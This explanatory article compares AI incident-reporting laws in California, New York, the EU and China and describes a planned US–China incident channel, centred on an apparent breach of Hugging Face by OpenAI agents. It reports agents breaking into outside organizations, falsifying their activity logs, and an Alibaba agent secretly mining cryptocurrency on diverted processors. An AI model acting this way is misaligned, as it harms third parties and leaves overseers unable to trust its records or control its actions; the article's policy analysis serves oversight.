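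Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Anthropic, a rival American developer, revealed in July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. These cases came to light through journalists, victims and the companies' own reviews, not through California's law on reporting AI incidents.

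### What the law requires

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), that law, SB 53, is the model for similar laws in New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares SB 53's reporting deadlines with those in New York and the European Union. China's deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Duty | Time limit | Maximum fine |
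|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the AI Act; 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, in a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
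| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China | Network operators report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the gravest security failures |

A short deadline is useless if the law does not cover the incident. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

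- unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

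Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. The agents falsified parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exception for tests did not apply, but would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The International Health Regulations have a lower threshold for reporting, because they require governments to report events that *may* become an emergency.

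A report to the state would not necessarily have informed the public either. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. The main benefit would have been that officials got the information without having to request it from OpenAI.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now wants the law to also require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it.

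The EU and Chinese rules may also have gaps. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the breach. China's rules mainly bind the organization whose network suffers the incident. A Chinese counterpart of Hugging Face would have to tell the authorities within hours, but the developer of the agents might not have to.

### Why silence from China is hard to interpret

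Chinese developers do disclose some incidents. Researchers at Alibaba voluntarily reported in a technical paper that an agent called ROME had, during training, connected to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to do either. The company's security systems flagged the activity. The behavior resembles what OpenAI's staff saw in May. But admitting to a contained failure in a research paper is easier than admitting to a break-in at another company or a government agency.

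Outsiders might hear of fewer AI incidents in China even if no one is hiding them. Chinese companies have less computing power, so they may run fewer tests with hundreds of agents at once. Foreign reporters can miss notices published only in Chinese. Chinese companies also release many of their models' weights, and a developer has no record of what a model does on someone else's computers. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack on it, it could not tell whether the attacker was using a model with released weights. OpenAI could trace the attack because the agents were running on its own systems.

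Other reasons involve government control of information. Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and restrict what anyone can publish before a fix is available. In 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. A Chinese company that discovers a dangerous AI incident thus has a strong reason to tell the government first and to be careful about telling anyone else. Drexel and Kelley point out that employees who speak out also risk detention.

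The Chinese government may therefore know about incidents that the public does not, or there may have been no such incidents. No measure reveals hidden AI incidents the way excess mortality reveals uncounted deaths. Ranking countries by known incidents would repeat the mistake of ranking them by official COVID-19 deaths, because the most open country would tend to look the most dangerous.

### What companies and governments did

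The companies acted fastest. OpenAI locked away the model that had driven the breach and delayed some of its largest training runs. In late September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents and, according to The Wall Street Journal, shelved the planned release of its next one. These decisions were expensive, but the company could reverse them at will. The breach itself came after OpenAI restarted the tests in July, within days of repairing its systems.

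The American government mostly relied on promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. In contrast, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that refuse.

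China has moved faster on a different kind of harm, from AI services that imitate human personalities. Its rules on these services took effect on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face announced the breach. A draft from December 2025 required providers to watch for emotional dependence and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect. This is good evidence that Beijing can make large AI companies change their products quickly, but little evidence of whether it would halt a valuable research project because of a worrying test result.

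### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. An earlier attempt failed in 2024, when Chinese negotiators in Switzerland dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Both governments became more interested in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking.

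On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI risks. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not given a starting date or specified which incidents would count or what information each side would share. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

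Experts disagree about what would trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites in either country without authorization. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The Medicare breach would have met neither test, and Australia is not part of the US-China arrangement.

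Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and its most important state reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The US government might therefore have nothing to pass on until a company chose to report an incident. China has tighter reporting deadlines and more control over its companies, but it falsely reassured the WHO in January 2020, which is a reason to doubt that it would share what it knew.
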